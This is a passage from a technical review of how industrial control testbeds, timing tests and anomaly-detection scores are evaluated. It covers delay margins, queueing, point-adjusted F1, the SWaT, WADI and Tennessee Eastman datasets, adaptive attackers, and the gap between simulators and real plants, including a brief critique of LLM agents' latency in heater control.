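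The tank report would still need to derive the test's 200-millisecond deadline from the process being controlled. If the tank takes minutes to overflow, a command that arrives after 300 milliseconds does no harm. If closing the valve too slowly could burst a pipe, 200 milliseconds might be far too long.

### Alarms that leave too little time

The same comparison applies to detectors. *RISK* looks for what it calls "too late to recover" states, in which an alarm sounds and the correct recovery procedure begins, but the process is already too close to its limit for the procedure to work.

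In its water-treatment example, the alarm sounds when the tank's level reaches 90, and the tank overflows above 100. During normal operation, the level peaks at about 95 after an alarm and then falls. In one attack scenario, the level is at 96 when recovery begins and is rising by 1.5 units a second. That leaves 2.7 seconds before the tank reaches its limit, but the inlet valve takes about three seconds to close, so the tank overflows even though the alarm and the valve both work as designed.

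Across the three testbeds, 392 of 517 scenarios ended this way. The median time left at detection was 5 seconds in the miniature factory, 18 seconds in the chemical process and 7 seconds in the water system. The times ranged from 1 to 45 seconds. An automated agent carried out the recovery steps, so the results do not include the time a person would need to notice the alarm and decide what to do.

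The researchers then set earlier alarms, limited how fast equipment could change and added intermediate recovery steps. They chose these changes without reference to the scenarios, and the number of cases that ended too late fell to 111. Earlier alarms can also produce more false alarms. Adding a published attack detector to the original systems helped less. One detector preserved the chance of recovery in 28% of the 392 cases, and another in 20%.

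The method searches for such states, so these percentages do not measure how often a plant would be in one. Two other attack-generation tools found them in only 7% and 8% of their scenarios on the same testbeds. When the researchers analysed a fertiliser plant's boiler offline, recovery came too late in one scenario, but the protection system shut the boiler down. The plant's engineers confirmed the finding was relevant and revised their guidance so that operators would intervene earlier.

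Alqahtani and colleagues claimed "detection within 5 seconds" for their simulated turbine. A claim like this also needs a comparison of the time recovery takes with the time left for it.

### Means, maxima and deadlines

Two controllers can have the same mean response time of 45 milliseconds and behave very differently. Suppose one responds to every command in exactly 45 milliseconds. The other takes 44 milliseconds for 999 commands in every 1,000 and 1,044 milliseconds for the remaining one. At one command a second, the second controller misses the 200-millisecond deadline about 86 times a day. Yet its 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of responses arrive, is 44 milliseconds, slightly better than the first controller's.

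A higher percentile would expose this fault if the sample were large enough. The 10,000 commands in the tank test would probably have included about ten such delays. If a delay affects only one command in 100,000, the test has a 90% chance of missing it, which is why the earlier calculation could not rule out some late commands every day. The longest observed response, 180 milliseconds, shows only that the worst case is at least that long.

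Engineers set an upper limit on a program's running time by estimating its worst-case execution time, the longest it can run on particular hardware for any input and internal state. They analyse the paths through the program and the behaviour of the processor. This analysis works well for a short PLC program with a fixed number of steps, and it can also work well for a neural network that performs the same calculation on every input. A language model's running time is harder to bound because it depends on the length of the answer and the number of retries. Designers can cut the model off at a deadline, but then they need a fallback to act in its place.

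An execution-time limit derived for a program running alone may not hold when other software shares the computer. Zimmerman (2019), in *Manufacturing Profile Implementation Methodology for a Robotic Workcell*, describes how the US National Institute of Standards and Technology looks for such effects on a testbed with two robot arms. The PLC logs the mean and maximum execution time of its control task every second. Zimmerman notes that a brief security task may show up in a detailed record over time even if it has no visible effect on overall production figures. He also found that production times had a slightly longer tail on the slow side. He says this is probably because the control and network equipment sets a minimum time for each part, while the delay it can add has no theoretical maximum.

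Jitter is the variation in delay from one message to the next. Measuring it between two machines requires clocks that agree. The clocks on the robot testbed, whose drift Zimmerman recorded, were typically within a millisecond of the master clock. That is not accurate enough to measure a one-way delay of about a millisecond, but one machine can time a round trip using only its own clock.

The test program can also hide delays if it waits for each answer before sending the next command. Suppose it is meant to send a command every 100 milliseconds for 1,000 seconds, and the system normally answers in 45 milliseconds but stalls once for ten seconds. The program stops sending during the stall, so it records one very late response among about 9,900 normal ones. A plant that kept issuing commands on schedule would have had about 100 delayed responses. The recorded mean is therefore 46 milliseconds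 instead of 96, and the recorded 99.9th percentile is 45 milliseconds instead of about nine seconds. To avoid this error, the program has to send commands on schedule and time each response from the moment the command was due.

### Delay in a feedback loop

Delay can destabilize a feedback loop even if no single command is disastrously late, because each correction responds to a state that the process has already left. When a shower reacts slowly, for example, a person who finds the water still cold turns the tap further, and the water then becomes much too hot. With enough delay, the corrections make the swings larger.

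Control engineers can calculate how much constant delay a loop will tolerate. They use its crossover frequency, which roughly indicates how fast the loop can correct errors, and its phase margin, which is how much extra lag it can take at that frequency before it becomes unstable. At a frequency of ω radians a second, a delay of τ seconds adds a lag of ωτ radians. Setting this equal to the phase margin gives the longest tolerable delay:

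delay margin = phase margin in radians / crossover frequency

A phase margin of 45 degrees is 0.785 radians, so a loop with a crossover frequency of 2 radians a second has a delay margin of about 0.39 seconds. To tolerate a delay of 30 seconds, a loop with the same phase margin would need a crossover frequency below about 0.026 radians a second, which corresponds to a period of more than four minutes.

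At the delay margin, the loop oscillates without settling, so designers keep the delay well below it. The formula assumes a linear loop with a single crossover frequency and a constant delay. Jitter can destabilise a loop that would be stable at any constant delay in the same range, which is another reason to report more than the mean delay.

### The paused heaters

The heater experiment in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* shows what can happen when a controller takes longer than planned. The language-model agents had to hold the average temperature steady while a fan cooled one of the two heaters. One agent proposed how much power each heater should get, and other agents checked the proposal and sent it back if it failed their checks.

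On the physical heaters, a decision took 34 seconds on average, and the longest of the 53 recorded decisions took 73 seconds. The heaters kept running on the previous command during each decision, so the temperatures read at the start were out of date by the end. The researchers attribute many of the extra rounds of correction to these outdated readings, and those rounds made the decisions even slower. The physical constants in the agents' prompts imply that a heater takes roughly 100 seconds to complete two-thirds of its response to a change in power. A much faster process might have become unstable.

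The emulated heaters had a fixed 30-second pause for planning. Decisions took 12 seconds on average, but one of the 148 decisions took 93 seconds. The table gives the average temperature error, presumably in degrees, for agents using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and for a PID controller, the standard feedback method in industry.

| Set-up | PID controller | GPT-3.5 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Physical heaters | 0.76 | 1.03 |
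| Emulated heaters | 0.21 | 0.62 |

The agents' error was about 35% larger than the PID controller's on the physical heaters and nearly three times as large on the emulated ones. The paper describes the two methods as performing similarly, which fits the physical results better than the emulated ones. On the emulated heaters, GPT-4o had an error of 0.82, and two LLaMA models run locally had errors of 1.88 and 2.12. Newer models may do better, but the paper still recommends PID control for loops where delay matters.

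Pausing the plant is a reasonable way to test whether a model chooses sensible actions when it has up-to-date readings, and it makes comparisons between models repeatable. In one example, a model's temperature forecast was 0.09 degrees too high after 3 seconds and 3.3 degrees too high after 30. Models sometimes ignored heat losses or took one large calculation step where many small ones were needed. There is little reason to expect such errors to disappear when the plant runs in real time.

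But pausing removes the delay from the loop, so the test cannot show whether the loop would be stable with that delay. Pausing also excludes any disturbance that arrives during a decision. The 93-second decision did no harm on the emulated heaters because the emulation was paused until the decision was made. Real heaters would have run on the old command for a minute beyond the planned interval. An emulator could include this effect and remain repeatable if it ran on the old command for the measured decision time before applying the new one.

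### Throughput, queues and bursts

The tank report gives a capacity of 1,000 messages a second. Above this rate, the backlog of messages keeps growing. Delays start to lengthen well below it, because messages arrive at irregular intervals and sometimes have to queue.

In the simplest model, messages arrive independently at random, one processor handles them in order, and handling times vary randomly around a fixed mean. The mean time that a message spends in the system, including its own handling, is then

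mean time = 1/(capacity − load)

In this model the times follow an exponential distribution, so it is easy to calculate how many messages miss the 200-millisecond deadline.

| Load (messages a second) | Mean time | 99th percentile | Later than 200 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 ms | 9 ms | Practically none |
| 900 | 10 ms | 46 ms | About 2 in a billion |
| 990 | 100 ms | 461 ms | 13.5% |

Raising the load from 900 to 990 increases throughput by 10% and mean response time tenfold. A report should therefore give throughput and response times measured at the same load. If the throughput comes from a heavily loaded run and the response time from a lightly loaded one, the system may be unable to deliver both at once.

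During a fault, messages no longer arrive independently. A burst pipe can trigger dozens of alarms at once, and devices that get no reply resend their messages. Suppose the load is 500 messages a second and a fault adds another 2,000 within one second. At the end of that second, 1,500 messages are waiting, and the system needs three more seconds to clear the backlog. About 3,500 messages miss the 200-millisecond deadline. Over an hour, the fault raises the average load by less than one message a second, so the queue formula still predicts a mean time of 2 milliseconds.

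Candell and colleagues simulated a chemical plant in which an overloaded network device made the controller miss sensor updates. The controller used the last known value until a new one arrived. At each step, a good connection turned bad with probability P, and a bad one recovered with probability R. In more than 2,000 scenarios, reactor pressure deviated significantly from normal when P was above 0.1 and R was below 0.18.

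The controller misses half of its updates whether P and R are both 0.15 or both 0.6, but the misses come in runs that average nearly seven updates in the first case and fewer than two in the second. Only the first combination is in the region where Candell and colleagues found significant pressure deviations, so the average number of missed updates would not have revealed the difference. The researchers concluded that a high probability of recovery was essential for keeping operating costs at the expected level.

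### What timing tests establish

Timing tests are very good at measuring the effect of a known change. Zimmerman first produced 1,000 parts on the robot testbed over five working days to check that production times were stable. He calculated that a batch of 35 would give the mean to within about 0.03 seconds at 95% confidence. When he then added 10 milliseconds of delay in each direction to the PLC's network traffic, the mean time to produce a part rose from 101.17 to 101.84 seconds, an increase far larger than that margin of error. If the extra 0.67 seconds came entirely from waiting for messages, producing each part involved about 33 consecutive round trips.

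This result would be hard to predict from the network delay alone. Zimmerman also warns that a security tool can use more network bandwidth without slowing production. A test that measures the finished parts shows whether production slowed in that workcell.

A single test run can also rule out a design. The language-model agents on the physical heaters took at least 10.6 seconds to make a decision, about 27 times the 0.39-second delay margin calculated above. Real sensors, networks and valves would add further delay, so an engineer could reject those agents for direct control of such a loop.

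## Detection scores and resistance to attack

The tank report states that the AI component scored highly on anomaly detection. Experimenters compute such a score by comparing a detector's alarms with a record of when something was wrong. The same alarms can receive an excellent or a terrible score, depending on how the experimenters make the comparison.

### Scoring by sample and by event

Suppose a detector judges every sample, meaning one set of sensor readings, as normal or anomalous. Precision is the share of flagged samples that belong to a real attack or fault. Recall is the share of attack samples that the detector flags. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall and poor precision, so researchers often combine the two in the F1 score, which is high only if both are high:

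F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Accuracy, the share of all samples judged correctly, is less informative because attacks are rare. About 12% of the test samples in SWaT, the water-treatment dataset mentioned earlier, are attacks. Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues (2023) point out in *SoK*, a review of how researchers evaluate industrial intrusion detectors, that a detector that never raised an alarm would be 88% accurate on SWaT. Readers therefore cannot interpret the 99% accuracy claimed for the simulated wind turbine without knowing what share of its samples were attacks.

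The area under the ROC curve avoids this problem. It compares attack samples with normal ones in pairs, so their proportions don't matter. But it summarises performance over every possible alarm threshold, while a plant's operators have to choose a single threshold.

Counting samples also gives long attacks more weight than short ones. In SWaT, the longest attack accounts for 63% of all attack samples, and there is no reason to think it was the most dangerous. When Lamberts and colleagues re-scored five published detectors on SWaT, one of them, a neural network, missed this attack and got a much lower recall than the others, although it caught most of the remaining attacks.

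The alternative is to count events, so that each attack is either detected or missed. This is closer to what an operator cares about, but an alarm that never switches off would be credited with detecting every attack. *Recording-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal OT Intrusion Detection* (Ozbek, El-Khatib and Yang, 2026) prevents this by letting each continuous alarm count towards only one attack. It separately reports how much of the attack-free time the detector spends in alarm. The paper describes the one-alarm rule as deliberately strict, since one long alarm may be a good response to a long campaign.

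### Point adjustment

Many papers use point adjustment, a hybrid of the two methods. The scorer treats every sample of an attack as flagged if the detector flagged at least one of them, and then calculates precision, recall and F1 by sample.

Suppose a test has 1,000 samples, of which 100 belong to one attack. The detector flags 20 samples, and two of them fall within the attack.

| | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
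|---|---|---|
| Attack samples counted as flagged | 2 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Normal samples flagged | 18 of 900 | 18 of 900 |
| Precision | 10% | 85% |
| Recall | 2% | 100% |
| F1 | 0.03 | 0.92 |

This detector flags 2% of the attack samples and 2% of the normal samples, so its alarms contain no information about the attack. Point adjustment credits it with detecting all 100 attack samples because it flagged two of them, while each false alarm still counts once. A detector that flags 2% of samples at random has an 87% chance of flagging at least one sample in a 100-sample attack.

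The effect is just as large on real benchmarks. According to *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021), random anomaly scores with point adjustment reach an F1 of 0.969 on SWaT and 0.965 on WADI, a related dataset. Without it, they reach 0.216 and 0.109, about the same as flagging every sample. SWaT's longest attack lasts more than nine hours, so flagging one second of it can count as detecting all of its roughly 34,000 seconds.

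The method has a sensible basis. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026), which still reports point-adjusted F1 alongside other scores, explains that a single industrial fault often affects many consecutive readings. An operator who gets one alert during the fault may not need another. But the method is wrong to let that one alert raise precision as well as recall. For cases where one warning is enough, *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) suggests a composite score that combines per-sample precision with per-event recall. The detector in the example gets 0.18 on this score instead of 0.92. Another remedy counts the whole attack as detected only if the detector flags at least a set percentage of it.

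Newer metrics have fixed much of the problem, though they remain vulnerable to selective reporting. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested them with random detectors on six benchmarks, which did not include SWaT or WADI. On the largest, a collection of 250 series with one anomaly each, a single random attempt rarely came close to the best real detector. Lyu then kept only the best of 41 random attempts, as a researcher might do by trying many seeds and publishing the best run. The best attempt reached 90% of the best real detector's score on 60% of the series when measured by area under the ROC curve, and on 98% when measured by affiliation F1, a newer metric that gives higher scores to alarms close in time to an anomaly.

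The area under the precision-recall curve was much less affected, at 8%. When a series has only one short anomaly, a random detector's ROC area varies widely around 0.5, so the best of many attempts can be high by luck. Its precision-recall area stays near the share of anomalous samples, which had a median of 0.34% in this collection. Lyu recommends that researchers report a single run or disclose the number of attempts. An inflated score is also easy to spot when the comparison includes a random detector, such as the one in *Position* (2024) that labels each sample by coin flip.

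### SWaT, WADI and HAI

Most published scores for detectors that monitor the physical process come from a few datasets. One comes from SWaT, a room-sized water-treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, with six stages that each have a PLC. Researchers recorded the plant for seven days of normal operation and then four days with attacks. They staged the attacks themselves by interfering with traffic between the PLCs and the supervisory system. Published descriptions list either 36 or 41 attacks.

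WADI is a water-distribution testbed that can take treated water from SWaT. HAI connects boiler, turbine and water-treatment equipment to a simulation of power generation, and its test data contain 50 attack scenarios. The dataset sizes below come from *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026), and the data have roughly one sample per second.

| Dataset | Variables | Training samples | Test samples | Attack share of test samples |
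|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 51 | 495,000 | 449,920 | 12.1% |
| WADI | 123 | 784,542 | 172,800 | 5.8% |
| HAI | 86 | 896,400 | 284,400 | 4.0% |

The same paper describes WADI as having 14 days of normal operation, which would be about 1.2 million samples. The 784,542 samples in the table cover only nine days, presumably because someone removed part of the recording or released a shorter version. Such differences matter when researchers compare scores, but Conti and colleagues found that almost no papers using SWaT state the version.

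A detector usually learns normal behaviour from the training recording and looks for departures from it in the test recording. This works only if normal behaviour stays the same. *DAICS* (2020) reports that one conductivity sensor in SWaT ranges from 251 to 272 microsiemens per centimetre in the training data and from 168 to 267 in the test data. A detector that has learned the training range will raise false alarms on harmless readings below it. The paper also notes that some researchers leave such sensors out of their models. If they choose which sensors to drop by comparing the two recordings, they are using test information that a plant operator would not have in advance.

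The labels are also uncertain. An attack on SWaT can take some time to affect the process, and the effects can continue after the attack ends. An alarm during the recovery counts as false even though the water is still disturbed. Because the researchers ran each SWaT attack only once, the data are weak evidence of how reliably a detector catches any particular kind. If a detector caught an attack in its single run, the formula for tests without failure still gives an upper limit of 95% on the probability of a miss.

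A single score can hide large differences between kinds of attack. Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026), in *Between Zeros and Ones*, sorted stretches of data by how the readings behaved, such as drifting slowly, jumping suddenly or repeating a pattern. Repetition dominated the attacks in WADI, while HAI had more sustained drift and oscillation, so a good score on one dataset is weak evidence about the other. On SWaT, a standard classifier's F1, averaged over the classes, was 85.44% when it only had to separate attack from normal, but 37.84% when it also had to identify the behaviour. Some of that drop is unsurprising, since the second task is harder and the behaviour labels came from simple formulas. Identifying the behaviour still matters to an operator, who might shut the process down after a sudden jump but only recalibrate a sensor after a slow drift.

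### Detectors that recognise the recording

When normal data and attack data come from separate recordings, a detector can score well by learning to tell the recordings apart. The network might have been busier during one recording, or the reactor might have started at a different temperature. Ozbek and colleagues checked for this problem in the dataset from ProvICS, the testbed that connects a Raspberry Pi to a simulated reactor.

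The researchers first compared the normal recording with the part of the attack recording that came before any attack. Computer and network data clearly distinguished the two, even though neither contained an attack. They then scored the same detectors twice, once by comparing attack samples with the separate normal recording, as is conventional, and once by comparing the same samples with quiet periods from the attack recording.

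Detectors that combined the computer and network data had an area under the ROC curve up to 0.54 lower in the second comparison. The area cannot exceed 1, so in the worst case it fell to 0.46 or less, no better than guessing. Measurements of the physical process, which had looked weaker, became the best single source of data.

The gap may not be entirely an artefact, because the quiet periods may contain lingering effects of earlier attacks, which would make them harder to tell from attack samples. Ozbek and colleagues warn that leaving out the minutes around each attack might not remove these effects completely. They found a smaller gap on HAI, and its size depended on which normal data they used as a reference. Still, the check takes little effort, and a high score from separate recordings deserves little confidence without it.

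### The review of 609 papers

Lamberts and colleagues examined 609 papers, published up to 2021, that each proposed an industrial intrusion detector. Only a third of the papers used any public dataset, and only 16.4% used more than one dataset of any kind. The researchers counted 186 different metrics. Another 157 papers gave no quantitative metric and described the results in words or graphs.

Of the 265 papers that reported recall, at least a fifth gave no figure that depended on handling normal data correctly, so a detector that always raised an alarm would have received a perfect score in those papers. Metrics that score each sample separately made up 89.8% of all metrics used, although researchers had known since 2014 that these can mislead on time-series data. Only 16 papers used the newer metrics designed for such data.

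On average, each paper compared its detector with 0.5 others, although at least six earlier papers had used a dataset and a metric that it also used. Researchers may therefore have built many detectors without finding out which are best.

These counts stop at 2021, when the share of public datasets was rising. More recent evidence does not suggest that the problems have gone away. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) collected 18 reviews and comparative studies published since 2019, which together cover 83 datasets. Only 15.7% of the datasets came from working operations. Fewer than half of the 18 studies rigorously separated training and test data, two met the requirements for reproducibility, and none reported testing detectors on a live data stream.

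### What shared datasets are good for

Despite these faults, the public datasets let different research groups test their detectors on the same readings and rerun them years later, which private tests do not allow. Papers that use SWaT compare their detector with 2.4 others on average, nearly five times the average for the whole field. Public data also let outsiders find mistakes. Without such data, they could not have re-scored the five detectors on SWaT or discovered that random numbers score well under point adjustment.

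Shared data can also show when a detector is more complex than it needs to be. Conti and colleagues cite a study in which principal component analysis, a simple linear method, reached an F1 of 0.879 on SWaT. They also cite an F1 of 0.81 for MAD-GAN, a far more elaborate neural network. The ranking is uncertain because the two papers may have used different versions of the data or different scoring rules. But a researcher whose new detector cannot beat the linear method under identical rules has a good reason to stop before anyone spends money on a plant trial.

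A recording of an attack cannot show how the rest of the attack would have changed if an operator had closed a valve after the first alarm. Alqahtani and Hammoudeh note that static benchmarks do not allow controlled experiments, so researchers need a testbed to run them.

### The false-alarm budget

A detector that makes one decision every 30 seconds makes 2,880 a day. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of normal samples, operators get about three false alarms a day, and at 1% they get about 29.

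Suppose the plant has one real attack a year and the detector always catches it. At the lower rate, the detector raises about 1,050 false alarms a year, so about one alarm in 1,050 is real. At the higher rate, about one in 10,500 is real. Operators who investigate hundreds of alarms and find nothing will probably pay less attention to the next one.

Precision can be much higher on a dataset than in a plant, because attacks are far more common in the dataset. On SWaT's test data, a detector with 90% recall that wrongly flags 1% of normal samples would have a precision of 93% and an F1 of 0.91. In the plant with one attack a year, about one in 11,700 of its alarms would be real.

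A better procedure is to set a ceiling on the false-positive rate before anyone scores the detector. If the detector makes 20,160 decisions a week and the operators can tolerate one false alarm in that time, the ceiling is about 0.005%. The engineers then use normal data to set a threshold that meets the ceiling, and report the recall at that threshold.

A detector with an excellent area under the ROC curve can still miss many attacks at a low false-positive rate. If the anomaly scores of normal and attack samples follow two bell curves of equal width, an area of 0.99 corresponds to a recall of 58% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and 27% at 0.005%. Under the same assumption, an area of 0.838, the better of the two figures reported for RESILAGENT, corresponds to a recall of under 5% at 0.1%. Real scores rarely follow bell curves exactly, so evaluators need to measure recall at the chosen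 false-positive rate instead of inferring it from the area.

Showing that a detector stays within a limit on false alarms also takes a lot of normal data. SWaT's test recording contains about 4.6 days of normal operation. If a detector raised no false alarms in that time, the zero-failure bound on its false-alarm rate would still be between four and five a week. Several months of ordinary plant data, including maintenance, start-ups and seasonal changes, would be more informative than another staged attack.

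These calculations treat every wrongly flagged decision as a separate alarm, which overstates the number of interruptions if false alarms come in runs. An hour-long disturbance could produce 120 flagged decisions but only one call to the control room. Many brief alarms are worse for the operator than a few long ones. Lamberts and colleagues plotted alarms over time on SWaT and found that the detector that did best on many metrics was arguably the least usable, because it raised a great many short false alarms.

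### Attackers who adapt

A detector that meets its false-alarm budget and catches every attack in a dataset may still fail against a real attacker, who can choose the kind of attack the detector is worst at noticing. Random faults, such as pump wear, are not chosen to evade detection, and engineers can estimate how often they occur from maintenance records and reproduce those frequencies in a test.

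A scripted attack is a sequence that the experimenters wrote in advance. It is repeatable, which makes it useful for comparing detectors, but the experimenters alone decide how often it occurs in the test. The attacks in SWaT, WADI and HAI are all scripted. The recordings are fixed, so nobody designed these attacks to evade a detector developed later.

An adaptive adversary studies the defence, changes the attack until it works, and may also hide the effects. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant, played back recordings of normal readings to operators while it interfered with the machines. A detector that received only those readings would have found nothing unusual, however well it scored on a benchmark. To detect the attack, it would have needed a measurement that the attacker did not control. A detector that learns what is normal from recorded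 data can also learn to treat an attacker's activity as normal if the attacker was already present during the recording.

Suppose a detector catches all 36 attacks in a test. The formula for successes in a row gives an upper limit of 8% on the probability that it misses the next one. That limit would be valid for random faults drawn from the operational profile, but it is not valid for attacks, because an attacker will look for one that the detector misses, so the next attack will not be a random draw from the same population.

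If a detector misses one attack variation in 1,000, a randomly chosen variation has a 0.1% chance of getting through. But an attacker who can try variations on a private copy of the detector has a 95% chance of finding one that it misses within 3,000 attempts, and can then use that variation on the plant. The chance of a miss during the real attack could therefore be close to 100%. That chance depends on the attacker's knowledge, patience and access, and a list of past attacks contains no information about these.

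The search method can greatly affect the measured failure rate. In the *RISK* experiments, the method built to find unrecoverable situations produced them about ten times as often as the two other attack-generation tools.

A list of attacks withstood is still useful because it shows that the detector handles those attacks under the tested conditions. A single miss reveals a weakness. A more demanding test gives an independent team full knowledge of the detector and a fixed time to defeat it. If the team fails, the report can state how long the team tried and what access it had, so that a plant owner can judge whether a likely attacker could do more.

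## Whether simulator results hold on real plants

The argument for installing the invented tank system assumes that testbed results will hold in the plant. Researchers can check this by running the same detector or controller in both settings. Such comparisons are scarce, partly because companies rarely release plant data. Most of them test detectors, and they usually use the same simulated chemical plant.

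### The Tennessee Eastman process

The Tennessee Eastman process is a computer model of a chemical plant that Downs and Vogel published in 1993. The modelled plant uses a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper to make two liquid products from gases. Researchers can switch on any of about 20 standard faults and record some 50 measurements and control signals. Hartung, Franks and colleagues write in *Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data* (2023) that researchers test virtually every new method for detecting faults in chemical processes on this model.

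In one comparison, 27 neural-network methods got F1 scores between 0.907 and 0.970. One of them, an untrained network included as a baseline, scored 0.9333 and came 11th. Seven other methods got the same score to four decimal places. This may be because a detector that flags every sample as faulty scores 0.9333 if seven-eighths of the samples are faulty.

The benchmark has other features that make it easy. Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, point out that its faults begin as sudden steps and last for the whole test run, and that the simulated plant has only one operating point. According to *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024), a single anomaly accounts for about 65% of the anomalous time steps in a version of the data from the security company Kaspersky, much as one long attack dominates SWaT.

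### Thirty detectors on a small distillation plant

Hartung and colleagues (2026) tested 26 deep-learning methods and four classical ones on the Tennessee Eastman data and on data from a real distillation plant at the Technical University of Munich. The plant has two columns, 34 sensors and actuators, and a capacity of five tonnes a year. The researchers ran it with water, with a mixture of butanol and water, and with a reactive mixture of ethers. The anomalies, some spontaneous and some induced, included clogging, overheating, faulty instruments and operating errors. Each method had up to 24 hours of computing time on the same prepared data.

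| Data | Average F1 | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee Eastman | 0.859 | 0.497 | 0.911 |
| Plant with water | 0.428 | 0.104 | 0.531 |
| Plant with butanol and water | 0.538 | 0.291 | 0.624 |
| Plant with ethers | 0.629 | 0.215 | 0.718 |

The average F1 score across the three real datasets was 0.532, down from 0.859. It is hard to tell how much of this large fall comes from worse detection, because F1 also depends on the share of anomalous samples, which was 25% of the test samples with water, 41% with butanol and 36% with ethers. Under the ordinary definition of F1, a detector that flagged every sample would score 0.40, 0.58 and 0.53. These figures are only a rough guide, because the researchers used a variant of F1 that scores overlapping time intervals. Still, the average method apparently did little better on the real plant than flagging every sample would have done.

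The area under the precision-recall curve supports the same conclusion. It fell from an average of 0.906 on the simulated data to 0.361 on the real data, where a random detector would score about 0.34, the average share of anomalous samples in the three real datasets. The study is therefore good evidence that these methods struggled on the real plant, but weaker evidence about how much worse they performed there than in simulation, because a detector that always raises an alarm may also score well on the simulated data.

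Hartung and colleagues conclude that deep learning beat the classical methods on the real data. The best deep method on each dataset scored 0.624 on average, and the best classical method scored 0.562. This comparison favors deep learning because it picks the best of 26 deep methods but the best of only four classical ones. *Supporting Information for: Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (2026), which the same researchers released four months earlier, states in its abstract that simple techniques such as principal component analysis often match or beat more complex ones. Both statements can be true if only a few of the deep methods did well.

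In *NoBOOM*, Wagner, Hartung and colleagues (2025) went beyond small university plants by publishing labelled data from a running process at the chemical company BASF, along with data from laboratory and pilot plants. They could not share every detail of the BASF process, and its data have far fewer annotations than the university data, so a researcher might find that a detector missed an anomaly at BASF but be unable to find out why. Operators of the small plants recorded the cause of each anomaly, although those plants are less realistic.

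One of those small plants is a laboratory still. In *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods*, Arweiler, Jungjohann and colleagues (2025) report that methods with excellent results on the simulated Tennessee Eastman process did very poorly in preliminary tests on data from the still.

### Where the gap comes from

Hartung and colleagues attribute the lower scores to three differences between the real plant and the simulation. Sensor noise was 5 to 20 times higher in the real plant. Real faults developed gradually and early on looked like normal variation. The plant's controllers also masked faults by compensating for them. If a heater gets dirty, for example, the controller supplies more power to keep the temperature normal, so a detector has to monitor power as well as temperature.

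A better simulator could include all three. Engineers can measure the noise on real sensors and add it to the simulated readings, let faults grow slowly, and keep the simulated controllers running. Some noise will still be hard to imitate. Werner, Arweiler and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Batch Distillation Process Simulation for a Large Hybrid Dataset*, found spikes in the flow readings from the laboratory still, which they attribute to gas bubbles passing through the sensor.

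**Sensor faults.** A simulator can easily reproduce a frozen or drifting sensor, at the frequencies found in maintenance records.

**Unmodelled dynamics.** Werner and colleagues took an existing model of a still and added a small vessel that holds liquid after the condenser, which substantially improved the match with the experiments. Engineers can correct an omission like this once they notice it, but they notice only the omissions that affect the runs they compare. Some known effects are also difficult to model. Werner and colleagues' simulator cannot represent foaming, for instance.

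As a plant ages, its valves wear, pipes clog and catalysts lose their activity. A simulator can represent a worn valve, but only measurements from the plant can show how worn a particular valve is now, so engineers have to keep updating the model for as long as they use it.

Operators on real plants open valves by hand, postpone repairs and work around awkward procedures. Experimenters can script some of these actions or have real operators run a simulated plant. They are unlikely to anticipate everything that tired operators do on a night shift, so even a better simulator can only partly reproduce how operators affect a real plant.

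Temperatures and flows change quickly during start-up and shutdown. A sufficiently detailed model could simulate both phases, but there is little evidence on how well detectors work in them, because Hartung and colleagues removed both from their data and Werner and colleagues did not simulate them.

Simulators can handle product changes fairly well. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (Islam and Carden, 2026) uses an extended version of the Tennessee Eastman simulator that can vary the proportions of its two products. It compares one detector trained on data from three product mixes with three detectors that were each trained on a single mix. The separate detectors did somewhat better on ordinary faults, with an average F1 of 0.53 against 0.46 for the combined detector.

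The researchers then switched the mix without giving the detectors any signal of the change. In the worst case, the pooled detector flagged the switch in only two of nine runs, while the separate detectors flagged every one. The test favours the separate detectors, because each was set up to expect a particular mix, whereas the pooled detector had been trained to treat all three as normal. Still, it shows that a detector trained on everything a plant makes can miss one of those products being made at the wrong time. The result comes entirely from simulation, and Islam and Carden call for tests on physical equipment.

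Making a vessel ten times larger in every dimension multiplies its volume by a thousand but its surface area by only a hundred, so it loses heat much more slowly for its size. A simulator can calculate this effect, but corrections fitted to a small plant may be wrong for a large one. Arweiler and colleagues chose distillation partly because engineers can learn about large plants from small ones.

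Traffic from other equipment on a plant's network can delay messages. Experimenters can record this traffic and replay it on a testbed, which makes the delays there similar to the plant's until someone connects another device to the plant's network.

### The same disturbances on two processes

In most comparisons, the faults change along with the plant, so a detector may do worse because the new faults are harder to find. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, reduced this problem by constructing disturbances in the same way for the Tennessee Eastman process, which has 53 channels of data, and a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium, which has 143.

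Blakely altered recordings of normal operation. Each disturbance is a recipe that specifies the kinds of instrument it needs. The flow oscillation, for example, adds a wave to a flow reading, makes a related pressure respond and leaves the pump signal unchanged. The size of each change depends on the range of the channel it affects, so the same recipe works on both processes. The main results come from the second of four severity levels, where readings often move well away from normal but stay within their permitted range, so a simple limit alarm would not go off.

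The 11 detectors belong to four families: four are classical statistical methods, two are neural networks, two look for broken relationships between channels, and three estimate which channels influence which. Blakely trained each detector separately for each process, on normal data from that process, and used the same settings for both processes. The allowed false-alarm rate was 0.1% of normal samples, or roughly three false alarms a day.

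The table gives the share of disturbed samples that the best classical and best neural detector flagged within this budget.

| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Classical, sodium loop | Neural, simulator | Neural, sodium loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow oscillation | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Small set-point changes resembling an operator's | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Control loop pushed towards instability | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
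| Related readings shifted together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
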